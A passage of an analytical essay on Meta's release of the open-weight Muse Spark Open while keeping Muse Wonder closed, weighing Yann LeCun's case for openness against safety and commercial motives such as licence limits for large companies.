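| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters | Open, with commercial limits |

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports Wang as saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. This is a change from July 2024, when Meta published the largest Llama model it had. LeCun told the Senate that Meta need not open every model, so the change does not contradict his testimony. But Meta no longer meets the standard he gave Fridman, that some of the best base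 models had to be open.

How far this falls short depends on which of LeCun's reasons one considers. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, considers Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some distance, though behind the best Chinese ones. He thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would make it a version behind even before Muse Wonder appeared. A team adapting a model to the languages of Senegal could still do excellent work with it. But a policy of publishing the second-best model does less to address LeCun's worry that a few companies will control the most powerful assistants.

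Meta added the safety training because it cannot rely on filters around the model once the weights are released. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports strong safeguards in every category the company measured, and advertises that the model runs on two desktop computers. At one byte per parameter, its 816 billion parameters take up 816 gigabytes, which fits in the roughly 1,000 gigabytes the two machines have together. Someone with that equipment can use the model without Meta being able to monitor it, and anyone able to retrain it can try to remove the safeguards. Meta accepted this risk for Muse Spark Open. It has not published enough about Muse Wonder for outsiders to tell how much safety influenced its decision to keep that model closed.

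Money is at least as good an explanation. Zuckerberg's argument that Meta lost little by giving its models away is weaker now that the company offers the Muse models to developers as a service. Lambert notes that companies with monthly revenue above $20 million need a separate licence to deploy Muse Spark Open in their products, and that the conditions also cover the model's outputs. Meta's policy changed as the commercial case for openness weakened, although LeCun's democratic case was as strong as before.

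Zuckerberg still makes that case about other companies. According to Kitson, he suggested on the Sources podcast that competitors could create danger by keeping their most powerful models secret. Meta was also keeping its most powerful models secret by then.
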